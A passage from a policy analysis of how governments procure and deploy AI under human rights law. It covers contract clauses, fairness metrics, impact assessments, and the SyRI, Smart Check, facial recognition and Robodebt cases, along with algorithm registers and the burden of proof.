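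An office that filled in Annex G with "at least 85% accuracy" would have to accept this tool, which classifies 89.6% of claimants correctly. That figure means very little, because a tool that flagged nobody would score 98%. Annex C would reveal the problem, because it requires the supplier to document accuracy for specific groups, but documenting a bad result doesn't breach the contract. The office could argue that the supplier failed to reduce bias under article 3, but it would then have to argue about what counts as appropriate.

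Chile's equity metrics would reveal the difference only if the office chose the formula carefully. The tool flags 21% of Group A and 8.75% of everyone else, a statistical parity difference of 12.25 percentage points. Analysts often calculate the disparate impact ratio using the rates of the good outcome, which here is not being flagged. That ratio is 79% divided by 91.25%, or 0.87. Under a common rule of thumb from US employment practice, anything above 0.8 is acceptable, so the tool passes. If the office instead divides the rates of being flagged, Group A's rate is 2.4 times everyone else's, and the tool fails badly.

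It would be better for Annex G to say that the tool may wrongly flag no more than 10% of the innocent claimants in any group the office has listed. The tool would fail for Group A, and the acceptance clause would let the office withhold payment until the supplier fixed it. The office also has to know who really committed fraud. A test on old fraud cases covers only people who were already caught, so the office's investigators must check a random sample that includes people the tool didn't flag.

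### Updates, lock-in and exit

The tool may change after it passes this test. The EU clauses require a new conformity assessment when the supplier makes a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But the supplier is usually the first to know whether a change meets that definition. It would be safer to require notice of every update to the model, and to repeat the acceptance test each year and before any renewal.

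None of this helps when a supplier adds AI to software that the office bought years ago. Staff may start using a new feature that summarises case files, for example, although nobody has issued a tender or attached any clauses. The Working Group doesn't discuss this situation, but its definition of procurement is wide enough to cover it because it includes "obtaining" a system. Under the US memorandum, agencies are to have suppliers give notice before they add new AI features. Every public software contract could include a similar term and a right to keep new AI features switched off until the office has assessed them.

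Leaving a supplier can be harder than choosing one. There are so few AI developers that a government office may have no other supplier to switch to, though the Working Group sees some hope in open-source systems. Under the EU clauses, the supplier must return the office's data in a common file format, destroy its own copies on request and hand over the system's logs when the contract ends. It may not use the office's data for anything else unless the contract allows it. The clauses leave the right to keep running the model to the main contract. Without that right, an office that relies on the model to send out payments may have to renew so that next month's payments can go out.

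Lock-in also makes the law harder to enforce. In 2022 Denmark's data protection authority suspended the use of Chromebooks and Google Workspace in the municipality of Helsingør because of the risk that pupils' personal data would go to Google. The municipality had bought the products for all its primary schools. A buyer can investigate such a risk much more easily before every school depends on them.

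### General-purpose models

By late 2026 the Working Group's focus on narrow, single-task AI is a serious limitation, because an office is at least as likely to buy a general-purpose assistant, and the usual purchasing safeguards depend on a fixed purpose. The buyer must describe the system's intended use in Annex A of the European Commission's clauses, and the supplier's duties on risk, data and testing all refer to that description. If the description is "assist staff with their work", no test can show whether the system is good enough, and a caseworker may use the assistant both to draft a letter and to judge whether a claimant is lying.

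The office can partly address this by listing the permitted uses, testing each one and treating any new use as a new purchase. Drafting letters might need only a light check, while advice on whether to stop a benefit would need the full acceptance test. The contract can do little to stop a caseworker from ignoring the list, so the office would also need technical restrictions or regular log checks.

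### Officials who cannot test what they buy

These terms work only if somebody in the purchasing office can set a threshold, read the documentation and notice a misleading ratio, and the Working Group acknowledges that this is often not the case. It says that suppliers know more than States, and that purchasing officials have little time to question what suppliers tell them. Purchasing teams also often lack diversity and knowledge of human rights law, which makes them less likely to spot discrimination. According to the Working Group, most AI systems are trained using English and are less accurate in other languages. A supplier's demonstration in English would not reveal this.

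Sanchez-Graells draws a harsher conclusion from the same facts. He argues that governments can't regulate public sector AI effectively without enough State capacity, because this kind of regulation depends on procurement. A government that regulates through contracts relies on officials to write and enforce them, and if they can't, the rules have no practical effect. He wants a dedicated authority to oversee AI use in the public sector. He also argues for slower adoption, because governments are accumulating systems that nobody has properly checked.

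The Working Group proposes capacity-building and points to Rwanda's national AI policy, which provides for training in public procurement departments. Training is useful, but it doesn't answer the argument about timing, because officials keep signing contracts while they learn. Nor could every municipality hire someone able to run the acceptance test. Even SUSESO, a national agency with its own digital unit, relied on a university lab. A shared authority could do the testing for hundreds of small buyers, starting with uses like fraud scoring, where mistakes cost people their income. Sanchez-Graells makes the stronger argument on this point. However, slower adoption is harder to justify to an agency with 20,000 claims waiting, as SUSESO had in 2024, and delay harms those claimants too.

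Who trains officials also matters. In November 2026 Chile's government announced a memorandum with OpenAI under which the company will train public officials in AI for free (Olmos, 2026, *Expertos valoran acuerdo del Ministerio de Ciencia con OpenAI*). According to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), the memorandum, which the government describes as a non-binding framework, does not give OpenAI access to State databases. In the same article, the researcher Claudia López warned that future contracts could concentrate citizens' information in a single supplier. Officials may well learn useful things from OpenAI's courses, but they are less likely to learn how to challenge its claims or when to buy from another supplier.

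### How much leverage a buyer has

The case for using procurement to protect human rights assumes that buyers can get suppliers to behave better, and Chile offers some evidence that they can. According to the Open Contracting Partnership, many potential suppliers, even large ones, were unfamiliar with the ethical requirements, and GobLab's team had to write guides for them. Moya nevertheless told Kaye that the mandatory terms forced suppliers to analyse and document the impact of their systems. The terms also helped persuade colleagues in finance that these criteria mattered, and pushed Moya to find time for them. This is one official's account of two projects, but it is believable, and it suggests that the terms had these effects largely because they were mandatory.

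A single office has far less influence over a company that sells the same model in many countries. In paragraph 46, the Working Group advises businesses with this problem to join forces when they deal with AI developers. It doesn't repeat the advice in its recommendations to States, although the commentary to Guiding Principle 6 refers to States acting "individually and collectively". Central purchasing agencies are the obvious way for public buyers to join forces, because a supplier can refuse one town's conditions more easily than a whole country's.

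The effect of a buyer's leverage also depends on its aims. Under the EU clauses, the public body defines the intended purpose and the supplier agrees to deliver a system that serves it. An interior ministry that wanted to identify protesters could use the same articles on accuracy, testing and audit to get a system that identified them more reliably. The protesters would have to rely on a law, a court or a supplier's refusal to sell for protection.

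## Using AI in welfare, policing and migration

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights considers that harm can be particularly severe when States use AI, because people usually can't opt out of public services. Someone who needs social assistance usually has only one welfare office, whereas a customer who distrusts a bank's AI can often change banks. The argument is even stronger for the police and border guards, because much of their work involves people who don't want to deal with them.

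The Working Group also writes that researchers have mostly analysed harm from State AI after it happened. One of the two studies in its footnote, published in *Science* in 2019, found racial bias in software that US health systems were already using to choose patients for extra care. The study is a good example of late discovery, but it can't show how often authorities look for harm earlier, and an office that drops a bad system before launch seldom publicises it.

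### A human rights impact assessment, step by step

The Working Group wants States to carry out human rights impact assessments but gives them no procedure. Most of one can come from two other texts. Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021, and Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, revised it. Article 27 of the EU AI Act, whose start the EU has postponed, lists what public bodies must assess before they first use a high-risk system. For a welfare office that plans to score claims for fraud, the combined procedure would look like this:

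1. **Describe the system and its purpose.** The Dutch team writes down the problem, the goal, the legal basis, who is ultimately responsible and how the office could stop using the system. Article 27 adds how the system fits into the office's procedures, and how long and how often staff will use it.
2. **List the people and rights affected.** Under Article 27, the office must identify the groups that the system is likely to affect and the specific harm each one risks. Claimants' children belong on this list, because they lose the income too. The rights include social security, privacy and equality.
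3. **Rate the severity.** The Working Group gives companies three criteria, which suit an office equally well: how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. A stopped payment is grave for a family without savings. The office can repay the money later, but it can't undo an eviction.
4. **Consult.** Gerards and colleagues recommend a group of four to seven people in one room, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. All of them may be officials, so the office should also invite claimants' organisations.
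5. **Decide whether to proceed.** The team weighs the system's aims against the rights it affects, looks for safeguards and alternatives, and goes through the questions again if it changes the plan. It then advises for or against use. The responsible official or politician decides, and must expressly accept any remaining risk.
6. **Publish.** Article 27 requires the office to send its results to the supervisory authority, and a summary normally goes into the EU's public database. Publishing the whole assessment would let claimants check the reasoning.
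7. **Monitor.** The office must plan what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints, and update the assessment when circumstances change.

Gerards and colleagues suggest two two-hour meetings, followed by time for legal research and a final one-hour meeting. This is very little work compared with buying the system. But they warn that the procedure is difficult to apply to general-purpose AI, partly because the office usually can't find out what data the supplier trained it on.

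### How binding the Dutch assessment is

The Working Group wrongly calls the Dutch assessment mandatory for any algorithm that supports decisions in the public or private sector. The mistake may come from a motion that the Dutch lower house adopted on 5 April 2022. According to ECNL's *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI*, the motion called on the government to make the assessment mandatory before authorities use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A motion doesn't change the law.

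Dutch central government bodies agreed in 2022 to map the human rights impact of new high-risk AI. The ministry recommends this assessment for the task, but they may use a similar one, according to a December 2025 government letter in the Senate's file on algorithmic decisions, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (Eerste Kamer, 2025). The State secretary was still exploring whether to make an assessment more binding for certain algorithms, and promised the Senate an answer before the end of 2026.

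Even an authority that completes the form may learn little from it. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) evaluated ten completed assessments for the interior ministry, all of which used the older version of the form. Four were of high quality, but the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. Officials too often wrote from the organisation's point of view and neglected the citizens the algorithm might affect. The ministry invited dozens of organisations but only five sent documents, so the sample probably overstates the quality of the authorities' assessments.

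The same evaluation found that the exercise prompted colleagues to discuss ethics in every organisation, including those with poor paperwork. These discussions are useful, but a claimant who wants to know why the office considered a system acceptable needs the written reasons.

### What the High Commissioner added in 2026

On 18 June 2026, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report on States' own due diligence for AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The report covers AI that States design and develop as well as AI they buy, so it includes ministries that build AI with their own programmers, a case the Working Group left out.

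CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises the report as also recommending continuous assessment, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in use. States should look for cumulative harm to whole groups as well as harm to individuals. They should publish their impact assessments. People should be able to contest AI-assisted decisions and have a human review them.

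The most important addition is to step 5. The High Commissioner recommends that States refrain from using, or prohibit, any system in welfare, policing, migration or the military whose risks they can't effectively reduce. This is more useful to officials than the Working Group's recommended ban on systems that can't comply with human rights, because it also gives them a reason to wait when they don't know whether their safeguards work. Like the Working Group's recommendations, this one isn't binding.

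### Welfare: SyRI and Smart Check

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined personal data from many authorities to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and education. A flag went into a register and could lead to an investigation, but it didn't stop anyone's payments. Authorities used the system in poorer neighbourhoods.

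Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the State. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the State could use new technology for it. But the State kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and it had no duty to tell people that the system had flagged them. The court therefore couldn't check the State's claim that SyRI was a simple system, or rule out that it discriminated against poor people and migrants. It concluded that the law was too opaque to strike a fair balance between fraud detection and privacy, and the government didn't appeal.

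The judgment did not rule out a fraud model that people could inspect, and Amsterdam tried to build one. Its Smart Check screened applications for social assistance and flagged some for closer review. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in June 2025 after gaining access to its documents and developers.

The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each factor contributes to a score. It used 15 factors and left out nationality, gender and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and tested for bias. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, even without data on nationality. The developers gave some training cases more weight than others, which greatly reduced the difference.

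In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on roughly 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the project that November.

Smart Check therefore failed as a fraud model, but it succeeded as an assessment because the city found the problem early and stopped, unlike the Dutch authorities behind SyRI. But the early steps of the procedure would not have been enough, because the bias in real use only appeared when the city compared live results for different groups. A welfare office should run a limited trial and decide beforehand which results will end it.

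Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, opposed the project from early on because its members didn't want an algorithm to treat applicants as suspects at all. Better results on bias couldn't have resolved this more basic objection. The city consulted the council, which had no veto, and went ahead anyway.

### Police facial recognition

In *Glukhin v. Russia*, Moscow police used online images and metro cameras to trace a protester over a trivial offence. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of another protester without notifying the authorities of a demonstration, and a Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It held that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was not "necessary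 in a democratic society", and that live facial recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse.

The judgment gives courts and officials elsewhere in Europe a clear limit, but it has done little for protesters in Russia. Russia passed a law in June 2022 against carrying out the court's newer judgments, and it left the Convention that September.

UK courts have had more effect on the police, though mainly on how forces use the technology. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition in Cardiff, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was deficient, and it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court could treat the deficient assessment as a breach because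 the law required one, rather than merely recommending it. The force later rewrote its policy and resumed using the technology.

Since then, the UK has expanded its use of the technology faster than it has legislated. The Home Office announced ten new camera vans for seven forces in August 2025, and in January 2026 the government said it would increase the number to fifty. It consulted on a dedicated legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026. Until Parliament passes one, the police rely on common law, data protection, equality and human rights law, and their own guidance.

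Police may also keep using a system after learning that it is biased. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software that officers use to search for faces in the Police National Database, which is separate from live facial recognition cameras. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The *Guardian* reported that police chiefs had earlier raised the matching threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the change after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

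The police should not be the only body deciding how to weigh investigative leads against discrimination, even though some of those lost leads may have mattered and an officer is supposed to check each match. An independent supervisor could set a maximum difference in error rates between groups and order the police to stop using any setting that exceeds it.

### Migration

The Working Group says very little about migration. Paragraph 65(k) recommends limits, guidance and safeguards for AI in migration and border control, but the same sentence covers justice, policing, social protection, finance and conflict zones. The only other relevant passage criticises the AI Act's database exemption for migration authorities. The report doesn't describe any AI system used in migration, although people without secure legal status are probably the least able to complain.

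Mobile Fortify, a US facial recognition app, shows what a more detailed recommendation would need to cover. Immigration and border officers point a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government records for a match. According to an internal document published by the news site 404 Media in 2025, people can't refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

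The Department of Homeland Security listed the app in its public AI inventory in January 2026. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), one of the agencies using it, classed it as high-impact and already deployed, but had not completed its impact assessment. White House guidance from April 2025 calls for an assessment before agencies deploy high-impact AI. Agencies had a year to comply, so ICE may not have missed a formal deadline, but it was scanning people before it had finished assessing the risks to them. A useful recommendation on migration would forbid agencies from using such tools before completing the assessment, require officers to consider other evidence when someone disputes the app's match, and limit how long the government keeps the photos.

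### Algorithm registers and the closed part of the EU database

The inventory at least let journalists find out that the assessment was missing. The Working Group wants States to mandate public registration of AI used by public and private bodies. It cites the Dutch and UK registers as examples, but both cover only the public sector.

| | Dutch Algorithm Register | UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard |
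|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Public bodies at all levels; no general statutory duty | Central government departments and certain agencies, under a government policy; voluntary for councils and police forces |
| What an entry contains | Purpose, legal basis, data, human involvement, risks and any impact assessment | A short plain description, then the owner, purpose, role in decisions, data, risks and assessments |
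| Entries | Several hundred by the end of 2024 | 33 in January 2025, with more since |
| Compliance | In October 2024 the Court of Audit found only 5% of central government's 433 known AI systems in the register | Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised slow progress in March 2025, a year after the policy became mandatory |

The Dutch register had far more entries, but the Court of Audit's figure shows that the number of entries is a poor measure of openness, because officials can fill a register with harmless systems and leave out the ones that matter. The Dutch lower house had already asked for compulsory registration of high-risk central government algorithms in 2023. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that the motion arose from a complaint that authorities made little use of either the register or the impact assessment. A legal duty with a deadline, checked by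 an auditor who can compare the register with purchasing records, would probably work better than another request.

The AI Act will require suppliers of most high-risk systems, and the public bodies that use them, to register in an EU database that anyone can search. But Article 49 puts the entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section open only to the European Commission and certain national authorities, although these are the systems people most need to know about. These entries also require less information. A police force doesn't have to enter the summary of its fundamental rights assessment, so supervisors can't see it in the database either.

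Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public entry that revealed exactly which behaviour triggers a border check would help smugglers avoid the check. But the police can disclose their use of facial recognition, its purpose and its error rates without revealing who is on a watchlist. The exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only operational details.

### Notice and the burden of proof

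A claimant can learn from a public register that a system exists, but she also needs to know that it affected her. The Working Group recommends that States notify people before deploying AI systems and again when the systems affect their rights. A welfare office could put a sentence about the system on the application form and a fuller explanation, including how to ask for a human review, in any letter about an investigation. Police can't warn a suspect in advance, but they can usually notify the person once the investigation is over.

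Glukhin's case shows why the Working Group also wants to shift the burden of proof away from victims. The Russian police never confirmed how they found him, and Russian law didn't require them to record their use of facial recognition. The European Court accepted his account partly because the government offered no other explanation. Without that inference, he could hardly have proved his claim.

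In an Australian case that the Working Group cites in a footnote, the burden of proof fell on claimants instead. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the government spread people's annual income evenly over the year to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. It then asked them to prove, sometimes with payslips from years before, that they did not owe money. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people before a class action ended in a settlement. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so the case for putting the burden on the authority doesn't depend on how advanced the system is. The authority holds the records and chose the method, so it can explain both far more easily than a claimant can reconstruct them.

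However, an authority may struggle to prove that a system did not cause a harm, and weak claims could become expensive to defend. To meet this burden of proof, the police might have to reveal methods they have good reason to protect. Governments have also resisted much smaller changes. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

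The Working Group doesn't say what a victim would have to show before the burden of proof shifts. EU discrimination law offers a workable model. The claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side then has to prove there was none. In a fraud-scoring case, the claimant could show that the welfare office used the tool and then treated her worse. The office would then have to show that the tool worked within its tested limits and that the evidence justified the treatment. A judge could examine sensitive police information in private.

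In many countries, an office that stops a benefit already has to justify the decision. The shift would matter most earlier, when a flag leads to a home visit or months of scrutiny and the person has no formal decision to appeal.
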